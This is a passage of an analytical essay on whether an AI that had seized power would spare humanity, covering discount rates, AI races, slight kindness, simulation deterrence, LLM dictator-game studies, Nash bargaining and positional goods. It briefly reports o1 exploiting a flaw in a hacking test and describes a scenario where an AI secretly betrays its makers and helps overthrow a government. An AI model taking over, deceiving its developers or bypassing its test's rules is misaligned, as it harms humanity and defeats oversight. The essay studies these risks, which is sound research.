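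An AI can be impatient in this sense and still be far more patient than any human investor. If it values everything 1% less for each year it has to wait, a month's delay loses about 0.08% of the total value, 50 million times as much as the galaxies lost in that month. Greenblatt's threshold of a millionth corresponds to a discount rate of only about 0.001% a year. To keep the loss from a month's delay below a billionth, the rate would have to be under one part in 80 million a year.

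Fear of accidents could have the same effect. If an AI faced a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing everything until it had spread beyond the solar system, delaying that spread by a month would reduce the resources it could expect to end up with by one part in 12,000.

Impatience also makes distant galaxies nearly worthless to the AI. At a discount rate of 1% a year, anything a thousand years away counts for about a twenty-thousandth of its value now. Most of what such an AI wants is therefore nearby, and Earth is a much larger part of that, so the size of the cosmic endowment no longer makes giving humans a share a small sacrifice. It is some consolation that, as Greenblatt points out, an impatient AI has less to gain from taking over, particularly if a takeover is slow, and is more likely to accept a deal with humans. But it would also have a strong reason to choose the quickest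 way of preserving humans, which might be to scan them.

A race between AIs could make them lose more by leaving humans a share, even if all of them were perfectly patient. If two AIs have equally large industries that double every week, and one pauses for 30 days to move humans into shelters, the other grows almost twentyfold in the meantime. The pause reduces the first AI's share of their combined industry from 50% to about 5%. If the galaxies are divided in proportion to industry, that AI loses 45% of the cosmic endowment. With industries that double once a year, it would lose 1.4%, which is still nearly a billion times what an AI without rivals would lose from the same pause.

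Christiano considered this kind of conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. A delay of a few days would make almost no difference to the total the AIs get, but could greatly change each one's share. An AI at war might also seize land and materials that it would have left to humans in peacetime.

The AIs could avoid this by all slowing down together. Each would then again lose one part in 60 billion from a month's delay, but they would need a way to check that none of them was cheating. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview with Binder, discusses why competition makes it hard to sustain low growth. A race would also matter less if one AI got so far ahead that the others could not catch up, since the leader could then pause safely.

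Greenblatt's remaining condition is that the AI cares slightly about humans but never acts on it. He notes that people and organisations are bad at pursuing small, cheap aims outside their main work, because someone still has to plan and carry out the work. For example, a company that would pay a dollar to save a rare beetle may never find out that the beetle lives under its new car park. Greenblatt thinks this failure is plausible but unlikely in an AI, and an AI that was already reorganising a planet might be better at handling small side projects. It would have to act before people died, though, because it could not bring them back later unless it had already scanned them.

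An AI might also have many other minor aims that compete with humans for its resources. MIRI observes that if the billionaire in its comparison spent $77 on one thing after another, his $170 billion would run out before he had paid for three billion of them. Likewise, an AI can't devote a billionth of its resources to each of more than a billion things.

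## Why a low cost does not by itself produce a gift

A patient AI with no rivals could keep everyone alive using less than a billionth of what it will eventually own. The abundance argument's fourth premise is that it therefore will. Yudkowsky challenges this step in his 2024 essay for MIRI by comparing the AI to a billionaire, the French luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault. Arnault could send you $77.18 without noticing the loss, but he won't, even though that sum is the same fraction of his $170 billion as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output.

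Yudkowsky grants that Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive biscuit if he wanted to. But so could people with far less money, so his wanting the biscuit would explain the purchase far better than the size of his fortune would. The same is true of his gifts. In 2019 his family and company pledged €200 million, well over two million times $77, to rebuild Notre-Dame after the fire. His wealth made that gift possible, but it doesn't explain why he chose a cathedral, and it hasn't led him to give $77 to everyone who would like it.

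In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares (2023), who also works at MIRI, applies similar reasoning to an AI that is completely indifferent to humans. He points out that such an AI doesn't have to choose between Earth and the Sun, because it can take both. Living things are worth harvesting to it if they hold more energy than the harvest would use. Burning all the roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon in the biosphere would release about 2 × 10²² joules, which the Sun gives off in only 50 microseconds. But an indifferent AI has no reason to leave even that behind, or to leave a gap in its Dyson swarm for Earth's sunlight. Soares adds that it would have a reason to remove humans, because they might build a rival.

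An AI might also leave Earth alone because it wanted only a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky doubts that AI development would end there. If an OpenAI model escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, OpenAI would count it as a failure and build another. He also expects training on hard problems to make AIs persistent. In a 2024 hacking exercise, OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, started the program itself and had it print the answer. Even a lazy AI might build a successor that wasn't lazy, if that was the easiest way to get what it wanted. Many AIs could still be content with little, but a single ambitious one could take the sunlight unless the others stopped it.

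### Slight kindness

Christiano replies to Soares that complete indifference is unlikely. If an AI gains only a billionth or a trillionth more resources by killing everyone, almost any preference about humans, for or against, will outweigh the gain. So the size of the cosmic endowment does help, because it reduces how much the AI has to care about humans to spare them. *Slight kindness* means caring about human survival or welfare enough to spend a tiny fraction of one's resources on it.

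Christiano points out that most societies would spend more than a trillionth of their income on all sorts of aims, such as preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist. A trillionth of the world's annual income is about $100. The world spends more than $100 billion a year on conserving nature, around a thousandth of its income, though partly for people's own benefit.

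Christiano also argues that preferences form messily, so there are many ways an AI could end up caring a little about the civilisation that created it. Evolution did not select for kindness towards other species, yet many people have some. AI companies at least train their models on human writing and reward them for treating people well. He can see an argument for lowering the probability of slight kindness to 50%, but not to 10%.

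Messiness might help because a mind with many separate preferences has more chances of having one that favours human survival. If each of *n* preferences has a probability *p* of favouring it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a hundred preferences and a probability of 1% each, that is 63%. But the formula assumes that the preferences arise independently, and a single training process might leave humans out of all of them.

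Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion from the same messiness. If training gives an AI a hundred unrelated goals, he expects at least one that it can always advance a little further by using more energy. Both men could be right about the same AI, which would then have a weak preference for sparing humans and a strong preference for using every star. The outcome would depend on how it weighed the two.

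### Greenblatt's odds

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt assumes that AIs have already seized effectively all power against their developers' intentions. He thinks there is an 85% chance that they would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they prefer to or because someone else would reward them. He allows a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, so he multiplies 85% by 80% and gets about a 70% chance that the AIs would have such a motive and that it would be enough.

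Greenblatt then makes two adjustments. He sees a 30% chance that the AIs care much more, enough to spend over a thousandth of their resources, and this would usually overcome impatience or a race. Some AIs may also not want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large part of humanity. He adds two other causes of death:

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
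|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large part of humanity dies |
| AIs that actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | 25% of people die on average |

He puts the total chance of extinction at about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects an average of 35% of people to die, so the expected death toll is about half of everyone alive.

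Slight kindness mostly affects the top row, deaths from industrial expansion. Even if every AI had it and it always prevented those deaths, the risks in the other two rows would still leave roughly a 9% chance of extinction. An AI that would give up only a billionth of its resources to save humanity would not give up a weapon that raised its chance of winning by a thousandth.

These numbers are guesses, and they have changed. In the discussion of Soares's essay, Greenblatt first gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people after taking over. He later lowered it to about 20%.

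One reader of the Redwood notes accepts the structure of the argument but gives at most a 10–15% chance that AIs would care even a little. The reader assigns 1% to preferences from training, 1% to trade with humans in other branches of a quantum multiverse, and 5–10% to dealings with aliens. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 12% lowers the chance that a small motive exists and is enough from about 70% to about 10%.

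Greenblatt and the reader disagree most about kindness itself. In discussion, Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would be slightly kind at a little over 50%, while the reader put it at about 1%. The reader argues that an AI could keep caring about real humans as it became superintelligent only if much of its developers' alignment work had succeeded. An AI that had only half learned to care might instead create crude simulated humans who praise it all day. But if the alignment work had succeeded to that extent, the AI probably wouldn't have taken over.

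### From caring a little to giving a little

The reader also sketches an AI that cares about people. It loses one point for each person it kills, gains 10 points for each star it lets humans use, and gains 1,000 for each star it uses itself. This AI would give up the Sun to avoid killing everyone, because killing eight billion people would lose it eight billion points and using the Sun would gain it only 1,000. But it would never give humans a star just to make them richer, since it values its own use of the star a hundred times as much. People would get only what they needed to survive, which is much less than the abundance argument implies.

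Even humanity's survival is doubtful if saving it causes a delay. This AI values everyone's lives together at 8 billion points, or 8 million stars. A year's delay would lose it about 80 billion stars, so it would wait at most 53 minutes to save humanity. It would accept a month's delay only if it valued each person nearly as much as everything it could do with a star.

Greenblatt uses "slight caring" differently, to describe an AI that would give up a billionth of its resources however rich it became, as if it set aside a small budget for human survival. People often act this way because they start to run out of other wants or because they like variety. An AI with linear preferences might instead compare every use of each star and always choose the best one. In the same way, someone who slightly prefers coffee to tea, and never tires of coffee, may never order tea.

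Whether abundance helps humans depends on how the AI cares about them. If it gives them a fixed fraction of its resources, they get more as the endowment grows. But if it places a fixed value on human survival and values everything else linearly, a larger endowment makes humans less safe. A month's delay loses the same fraction of the endowment whatever its size, so doubling the endowment doubles the number of stars the AI loses, while the value it places on human survival stays the same.

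Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build an improved facsimile. He compares this to people who want to preserve nature but might redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals. A reserve filled with beings that suited the AI better would not help the people they replaced.

Christiano answers that anyone trying to help a species that can talk would ask it what it wants, and would try something else if the species regarded the help as murder. Soares thinks this kind of respect is only one of many forms that caring could take, and that most of them would turn out badly for humans. He conceded during the exchange that an AI might alter existing people to its taste instead of killing them.

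A small preference that conflicts with human survival could be enough to doom humanity, if a small amount of kindness is enough to save it. Christiano mentions an AI that wants to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre, and one that doesn't like people much. Greenblatt considers hostile aims unlikely, partly because an AI that reflected on its values would probably not endorse a goal so specific to the people now alive. But the same reasoning makes it less likely that the AI would especially care about keeping those people alive.

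Soares believes that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, and to keep caring as it becomes more capable and reflects on its aims, is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". He points to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a mind can combine high intelligence with almost any goal. He also cites the fragility of value, the idea that leaving out one part of what humans care about can ruin the result. If he is right, people can't count on an AI being slightly kind if alignment fails.

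Christiano's best counterexample is humanity, which acquired some kindness without anyone aiming for it. One species is weak evidence about minds produced by a different process, but it makes near-certainty either way hard to defend. Soares doesn't claim certainty about the outcome for humans, and allows that they might end up with a computer made from a spare asteroid, or even a star. But he thinks this matters little compared with losing the rest of the cosmic endowment.

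### Reasons from outside

An AI with no kindness might spare humans because someone else would reward it for doing so. If some alien civilisation cared about species like ours, the AI could keep people, or scans of their brains, to sell when the two met. It might also engage in *acausal trade*, in which agents that can never communicate each do what the other wants because each can work out that the other reasons the same way. Greenblatt notes that nearly all such agents might have better uses for their resources, but a few willing ones could be enough. Soares finds the sale of brain scans plausible, but says that the theory of cooperation between distant, like-minded agents has looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has examined it closely. The sceptical reader doubts that enough aliens would care about humans in particular so much that a trillion happy beings elsewhere could not make up for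 their loss.

Uncertainty about being in a simulation could also restrain an AI. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes that a future humanity with a friendly superintelligence should run many simulations of civilisations like ours, realistic enough to fool an AI that has just taken over. Any simulated AI that bound itself to leave humans alone would get ten real planets. If sparing Earth meant giving up only one planet, an AI that wanted as many planets as possible should spare it whenever it put the chance of being in such a simulation above one in eleven. Delay would lose the AI far more than a planet, so Matolcsi would increase the reward to match. *Alignment by default* makes the related point that when sparing humans takes very few resources, even a low probability of being in a simulation could justify it. Soares doubts that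 simulators would reward kindness to humans rather than something else. He also suspects that humanity's success or failure is already nearly settled. If success would take 75 lucky coin tosses, the branches of history where humans succeed could secure about a hundredth of a star for the others, even if they used everything they had. Matolcsi thinks the odds are much better than that, but he doesn't regard the plan as a reliable defence.

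### Language models dividing money

Several recent experiments test how generous current AIs are. In the *dictator game*, one player receives money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. In the *ultimatum game*, the other player can reject the offer, and then neither gets anything. A 2011 review by Christoph Engel found that people in the dictator game give away about 28% of the money on average.

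Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, ran the dictator game on eight language models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3 Haiku. They wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions and ran each ten times, for up to 100 results per model in each setting. They also varied the sum, the unit and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message). Most models usually split the money evenly. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away more than half, while Qwen more often kept the larger share. Gemini gave away far more when the instructions said "BTC" than "Bitcoin".

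Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked inside one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With 100 units to divide, it gave away 46.4% on average by default, 49.1% when the prompt called it generous and 22.1% when the prompt called it selfish. Of the model's more than eight million internal features, they picked out the 2,048 that differed most between the generous and selfish versions. They used 655 of these to build an adjustment, applied while the model was answering, that could move it towards an even split or towards giving nothing, depending on the adjustment's direction.

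The same adjustment worked in other games. In a trust game, where the model decides how much money to invest with another player, the adjustment raised the average investment from 16.4% to 43.2%, and reversing it lowered the average to 2.8%. In the ultimatum game, the adjustment changed both the model's offers and the smallest offer the model would accept.

Mood and assigned beliefs can also influence the models. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) had models divide pots of $5 to $15 in whole dollars. Models that reason before answering gave more after the experimenters induced sadness, while the effect on other models was inconsistent. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) assigned greedy, fair or selfless beliefs to six models in 2,700 simulated ultimatum games. It compared their play with the behaviour expected of people with those beliefs,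 such as a greedy proposer asking for at least 70%. This design tests how well a model plays an assigned role, not what it would do unprompted.

The even splits support Christiano a little. The models have evidently learned what a fair division looks like, and most choose one without being told to. But the money and the other player are imaginary, and the model has no project of its own to spend the money on, whereas an AI that spared Earth would be giving up resources it had a use for. Einwiller and colleagues suggest that the models may lack self-interest altogether, or may fall back on fairness as a safe answer. The experiments by Zhang and colleagues also show how easily a model's generosity can change, so it might not survive the further training that would turn a model into a superintelligence.

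Yudkowsky makes a similar point about people. An easygoing friend who seems to have no wish to rule the universe has never been offered the chance. People's generosity in dictator games also depends on their options. In 2007 the economist John List let dictators take money from the other player as well as give it, and far fewer of them gave anything. An AI deciding what to do with Earth could likewise take it from the humans who already live there.

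## How large a share bargaining would give

An AI with no kindness might still leave humans a share if a fight could go badly for it. Suppose that each side could seriously hurt the other, and that both would prefer a deal and keep it. These assumptions are generous. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that by default each side would do best to destroy or disempower the other, even though both would be better off at peace. An AI that later grew much stronger might also break the deal.

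Bargaining theory starts from the *disagreement point*, which is what each side can expect if they fail to agree. If a seller would rather keep her car than take less than £3,000, and a buyer can get a similar one elsewhere for £5,000, they can settle on any price in between. For humans and an AI, the disagreement point is the likely result of a fight, and both sides will accept only deals they prefer to it.

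John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), proposed a rule for choosing one deal from the range. The rule selects the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains, each measured from the disagreement point. In symbols, if a deal is worth *u*₁ and *u*₂ to the two sides and disagreement is worth *d*₁ and *d*₂, the rule maximises (*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂). If both people in the car example care only about money, this gives a price of £4,000. Nash assumed that the bargainers are highly rational and equally skilled, and that each knows exactly what the other wants.

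### A worked example

Let *s* be the share of the cosmic endowment that humans get. Suppose they value it at *s* / (*s* + *k*), where *k* is a trillionth. A trillionth of the endowment, which is a twentieth of a star per person, then gets them halfway to complete satisfaction. The AI has linear preferences, so it values its own share at 1 − *s*. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking everything, so a fight is worth ½ to the AI and almost exactly ½ to humans.

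Humans prefer a deal when *s* / (*s* + *k*) is more than ½, which means *s* is more than *k*. The AI prefers one when *s* is less than ½. So both sides prefer any share between a trillionth and a half to fighting.

Nash's rule picks the share that maximises

[*s* / (*s* + *k*) − ½] × [½ − *s*].

The first bracket equals (*s* − *k*) / 2(*s* + *k*). Setting the derivative of the product to zero gives *s*² + 2*ks* − *k* − *k*² = 0, so *s* = √(*k* + 2*k*²) − *k*. Because *k* is so small, *s* is very nearly √*k*, or one millionth.

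The square root appears because the rule balances two losses. If humans get a share *s* well above *k*, they fall short of complete satisfaction by about *k* / *s*, and the AI gives up *s*. If *s* is a millionth, both losses are a millionth, and each person would have nearly 50,000 stars.

The share depends heavily on *k*. If a megawatt each gets people halfway, *k* is about 5 × 10⁻³² and the Nash share is 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which would still give each person more than a billion billion times as much power as the average person uses today. If people needed 500 million stars each to get halfway, *k* would be about a hundredth and humans would get 9% of everything.

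### Changing the odds

If humans would win a fight with probability *p*, their Nash share is about √(*kp* / (1 − *p*)), as long as *p* is much larger than *k*. In the table, *k* stays at a trillionth.

| Humans' chance of winning | Shares both sides prefer to a fight | Nash share | Value humans miss out on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 × 10⁻¹² to 90% | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.00003% |
| 50% | 10⁻¹² to 50% | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0001% |
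| 10% | 10⁻¹³ to 10% | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0003% |
| 1% | 10⁻¹⁴ to 1% | 10⁻⁷ | 0.001% |
| One in a million | 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | 0.1% |
| One in a trillion | 10⁻²⁴ to 10⁻¹² | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 71% |

This is good news for the abundance argument. Even with a one-in-a-million chance of winning, humans get 99.9% of what they could ever want.

Humans could also bargain if they had no hope of winning a fight but could do some damage. If a fight would destroy a fraction *c* of what the AI would otherwise get, the AI would give up at most *c* to avoid it, and the humans' Nash share is about √(*kc*). Humans who could ruin a millionth of the AI's prospects would therefore get about a billionth of the endowment.

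But a patient AI with no rivals is very hard to damage, because the vastness of space that makes a gift to humans a small sacrifice also makes their threats weak. If fighting humans would delay the AI by a month, it would lose only 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of the endowment. In the model, humans would then get about three trillionths of the endowment, which takes them three-quarters of the way to complete satisfaction. This assumes that sparing humans doesn't itself slow the AI down. If keeping people alive also causes a month's delay, the AI gains nothing by making peace and has no reason to bargain.

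The AI may also be able to make threats of its own. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, warns that a party could extort concessions by committing to do things the other side considers terrible. In the model, if humans had a hundred times as much to lose from a breakdown, their share would fall by a factor of ten.

### Why easily satisfied people bargain badly

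Agreement is easy when humans have satiable preferences, because almost any share will do, but this also makes them weak bargainers. Once the AI has offered them a millionth of the total, a share a thousand times larger would add less than a millionth to their satisfaction, so they would be foolish to risk a fight over it, whereas humans with linear preferences would hold out for half.

Economists have found the same pattern in more ordinary bargaining, where the weak side is the more *risk-averse* one, meaning that it prefers a modest certain gain to a gamble on a large one. *Divide the Dollar and Conquer More* cites a 1989 result by Alvin Roth that the more risk-averse of two players gets less than half under Nash's rule. In the model in Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), each player chooses how tough to be, and toughness makes talks more likely to collapse, so the player who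 fears a collapse more gets less.

Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, call this pattern "highly fragile" and examine exceptions where one side is more risk-averse almost, but not quite, everywhere. These exceptions don't help humans here, because an AI with linear preferences is not risk-averse at all.

Roth and Rothblum (1982) show in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* that risk aversion can also be an advantage when a deal might leave a player worse off than no deal, because the other side has to compensate the player for that risk. If there were a 40% chance that humans never received what the AI promised and ended up with nothing, the smallest share they should accept would be five times as large, and the Nash share would rise from 1 to 2.2 millionths. If the chance were above 50%, no share would be enough.

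### Where in the range a deal would land

At even odds, the largest acceptable share is 500 billion times the smallest, so we can infer very little about how much humans would get from the fact that both sides prefer some deal to a fight.

In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed an alternative to Nash's rule, in which each side gets the same fraction of the most it could gain from any acceptable deal. With these preferences, their rule also gives humans about a millionth. Real bargainers may follow neither rule. In laboratory games, an obvious split, such as half each, can influence people more than their attitudes to risk do.

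Nash's assumption of equal skill is hard to defend when one side is a superintelligence. A common way to relax it is to give the stronger bargainer's gain more weight in the product. If humans had only 1% of the weight, their share would fall about tenfold, to one ten-millionth. Humans would do much worse if the AI could make a single offer and refuse to negotiate. It would offer them barely more than a trillionth, which would leave them no better off than if they had fought and with half the value they could have had. If humans could make the only offer, they would get almost half of everything.

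For people with satiable preferences, only a share at the bottom of the range is dangerous. Ten trillionths would bring them 91% of the way to complete satisfaction and a hundred trillionths 99%, so they would hardly care about getting more than that.

Humans could also gain by hiding how easily satisfied they are. If the AI believed that *k* was a million times larger than it really is, the Nash share would be a thousand times larger. But a superintelligence would probably be hard to fool, and humans who bluffed too much could end up in a fight that neither side wanted.

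### People who care about the whole future

Some people want more than a comfortable life and have partly linear preferences, for example because they care how many happy beings exist in distant galaxies. To include this, let a fraction *w* of the value of having everything come from linear preferences and the rest from satiable ones. Humans then value a share at (1 − *w*) × *s* / (*s* + *k*) + *ws*. With even odds and the same *k*, the results are:

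| Linear part, *w* | Smallest share humans accept | Nash share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 30% | 2.5 × 10⁻¹² | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 40% | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 12.5% |
| 50% | 10⁻⁶ | 25% |
| 75% | 33% | 42% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

The share humans get from bargaining jumps when the insatiable part of their preferences reaches a third of the total weight. Below that, they would like far more than millionths of the resources, but they still settle for millionths because a fight puts so much comfort at risk. At 30%, the deal gives them the satiable part of what they want and practically none of the rest, so they miss out on almost 30% of the possible value. The division is therefore far from low-stakes for them, even though their preferences are mostly satiable.

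The timing of the bargain can matter as much as the preferences. Forethought points out that people who are already very rich have satisfied their limited wants, so their remaining wants may be linear and harder to satisfy with a small share. Suppose *w* is 10% but humans already hold a comfortable share that they would keep even if they lost a fight. They would then bargain only over the linear part, and with even odds of winning a fight they would hold out for half of it, compared with getting about a millionth if they had no secure share.

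Two sides with linear preferences gain little from a deal beyond avoiding the damage of a fight. Moorhouse and MacAskill see an exception where the same resources can serve both sides. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom could build a single society that is both blissful and wise. But an AI that wanted every star for computing and humans who wanted every star for happy lives might find no such shared use.

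Their compromise in which one side keeps only the Milky Way is more hopeful. One galaxy is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the endowment, but in the worked example that share would take humans 98% of the way to complete satisfaction. Nash's rule would give humans about 20,000 galaxies.

### If the AI is easily satisfied too

Humans would get a much larger share from an AI with limited wants. Suppose the AI needs a share *m* to get halfway to complete satisfaction, just as humans need *k*. If both numbers are small and the odds are even, Nash's rule gives humans and the AI shares in the ratio √*k* to √*m*. If the AI is as easy to satisfy as humans, each side gets half. If it needs a million times as much, humans get about a thousandth, which is still a thousand times what they would get from an AI with linear preferences.

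Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes deliberately training AIs to be risk-averse. In their example, humans are in charge and an AI would have a 50% chance of success if it rebelled. If its preferences are linear, humans would have to offer it more than half of the universe to keep it loyal. If its utility is instead 1 − e^(−0.01*w*), where *w* here is its wealth in dollars, an offer of about $394 is enough, even if the AI sees only a 51% chance that humans will pay. An AI with a coefficient 10,000 times smaller would need about $3.94 million.

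In this case the AI is the weak bargainer and gives up a real chance of ruling the universe for the price of a cheap phone. The proposal stops working when the AI is almost certain to win, because humans have to make payment more likely than a successful rebellion. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* also warns that AIs vastly more powerful than humanity would still be at high risk of taking control even if their unintended wants took few resources to satisfy.

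### Sharing before the growth arrives

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that rivals who expect resources to grow a thousandfold do better to share the gains than to fight.

The strength of this argument depends on what happens after a failed grab. Suppose a rival with logarithmic utility tries to seize 90% of the new total, and failure would leave it with what it has today. If the rivals expect total resources to grow by 50%, the attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 41%. If they expect a thousandfold expansion, the chance must be above 92%. But if the growth would happen even after a fight, and the loser would get 10% of the new total, the threshold is 73% however large the expansion is.

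An AI with linear preferences would be harder to deter. Even if failure would cost it all the growth, it should try to grab 90% whenever its chance of success is above about 56%, and further abundance would barely change that figure. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill argues, much as Drexler does, that the United States should much prefer 80% of a very large pie to an 80% chance of the whole pie, but an AI with linear preferences would value those two options equally.

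Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) analyzes a deal between the United States and China, both with logarithmic utility. The winner of a race for dominance would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser would have one. At even odds, each would accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of racing, so any split from 1% to 99% is better for both. If one side has a 99% chance of winning, it demands at least 91%, while the other would settle for about 0.01%. On average, the joint gain from a deal shrinks as the likely winner becomes clearer, so both sides can benefit from agreeing early. If AIs are likely to become stronger, humans likewise have a reason to negotiate while they can still demand good terms.

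An earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2040*, includes a deal in which an AI is the weaker party. In the scenario, a Chinese AI that secretly cares nothing for China approaches a stronger American AI that is loyal to its makers in 2028. They agree that the American side will get most of the resources in space and the Chinese AI the rest. The Chinese AI wants to do research forever and colonise the stars for resources, and has little interest in Earth. It will even help overthrow the Chinese government for an extra few percent of the resources, which would be billions of billions of stars by Yudkowsky's count of those within reach. The Chinese AI can bargain for so much because its wants have no limit. Humans in its position who wanted only a safe and comfortable Earth would have settled for far less.

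## Goods whose value depends on rank

The bargaining model mostly treated humans as easy to satisfy, but no amount of growth can satisfy some human wants. A *positional good* is one whose value to its holder depends on how much others have, or one where only a few people can have the best. First place in a race is positional because only one runner can win, while lunch is not, because your neighbour's lunch doesn't make yours less filling.

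The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He divided the economy into a material part, where technology keeps raising output, and a positional part, where goods are scarce in some absolute or social sense or get worse as more people use them. Hirsch never gave a short definition, but Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs one from his examples. It defines positional goods as scarce goods whose supply, at least for some time, can be increased little or not at all without a loss of quality.

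Others use the term differently. The economist Robert Frank calls a good positional if its value depends heavily on how it compares with others of its type, as the value of a smart suit does at a job interview. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift use the term for goods whose value depends on the holder's place in the distribution, such as education and political influence. A stretch of seashore is positional by Hirsch's definition but not necessarily by Frank's, because people can enjoy the sea without comparing their beach with anyone else's.

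### What growth cannot supply

These definitions run together status, unique things and authority over common decisions. Growth fails to supply more of each for a different reason.

Abundance cannot raise everyone's status, because status depends on rank. In a group of 100 people, the ranks run from 1 to 100 and always average 50.5, so one person can move up only if another moves down. If everyone's wealth doubles, nobody's rank changes.

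Extra wealth raises the price of unique things, such as an original painting or the house with the best view. Suppose every bidder at an auction is willing to spend up to a tenth of their fortune on the same Vermeer. If all the fortunes grow a millionfold, the same person wins and pays a million times as much. Winning depends on a bidder's share of the total wealth, which people needn't worry about according to the abundance argument.

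Authority is limited because a collective decision has only one outcome. A richer society may have more decisions to make, but people still have to share control over each one. If a trillion AIs joined 8.2 billion humans as equal voters, humans would hold less than 1% of the votes, even if every human had become a billion times richer.

In his book chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, Hirsch argues that no amount of growth can satisfy the desires for distinction, exclusive access and leadership. He expected growth to make the division of wealth more contentious, whereas the abundance argument predicts it will become less so. Once people have enough food and shelter, they want the suburban house and the top job, and there aren't enough of those to go round. As Tyssedal quotes him, the struggle threatens to "displace Smithian harmony by Hobbesian strife".

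Hirsch also thought that much of the effort people put into this competition is wasted. If every applicant for a job spends three more years at university, the same number of people get jobs and everyone has lost three years.

Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, replies that Hirsch defined positional goods far too broadly and never showed that their scarcity is a problem to solve rather than a fact of life. Advanced AI would shorten Hirsch's list. Hirsch drew on a 1958 essay by the economist Roy Harrod, who thought that most people could never have mansions and private parks because these need so many servants. Robots could do that work. A superintelligence could also copy a Vermeer molecule by molecule, which would satisfy anyone who only wanted to look at it, but collectors would still compete for the original.

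### Choosing to be poorer but ahead

In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published a survey that asked 257 staff and students at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between pairs of imaginary worlds. In the first world of one pair, you earn $50,000 a year and others earn $25,000. In the second, you earn $100,000 and others earn $200,000, with prices the same in both. About half of the respondents chose the first world, giving up half their income to earn more than others.

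The answers varied widely between goods. According to the findings quoted in the Overcoming Bias blog post *Mea Culpa*, physical attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods, and vacation time was the least positional. In Solnick and Hemenway's 2005 follow-up, health and safety were among the least positional. People also cared more about rank in good things, such as restaurant meals, than in bad things, such as painful dental work. This partly supports the abundance argument, because people value several of the things an AI could most easily give them, including health, safety and free time, mainly for their own sake.

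The income figures are less encouraging. A reader of Overcoming Bias quotes results, apparently from the follow-up, in which 33% chose to earn $50,000 and be ahead of others rather than earn $100,000 and be behind. When the two incomes were $200,000 and $400,000, 48% chose to be ahead. Under logarithmic utility, halving your income would hurt equally in both cases, so the rise suggests that the amount itself starts to matter less as people get richer. Someone who had all the material comfort they could use, and cared even slightly about rank, might give up half a galaxy to have more than their neighbours.

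The respondents were choosing between imaginary worlds, so they gave up nothing real by choosing to be ahead. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* reports new surveys and evidence from real choices, and concludes that people care about what they can buy rather than how they compare with others. Many migrants, for example, leave a respected position in a poor town for a badly paid job in a rich city. But moving usually makes them much more comfortable materially, and it would not do that for someone who already owned a moon.

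People may also need only a small lead over others. The University of Vermont summed up a later survey by Solnick with the phrase "just ahead of the Joneses". Such a lead doesn't require a vast fortune, but households can't all be ahead of their neighbours.

### The neighbours' pay

Studies of happiness avoid the problem of imaginary choices. Luttmer (2005), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, used interviews with 8,944 Americans living as couples, whom researchers followed from 1987 to 1994. Participants rated their happiness from 1 to 7, and Luttmer compared their ratings with average earnings in their area. Among people with the same income, those with richer neighbours were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings reduced a person's happiness about as much as an equally large fall in their own income. The link was stronger for people who socialised more with their neighbours, which suggests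 that comparison was at least part of the cause.

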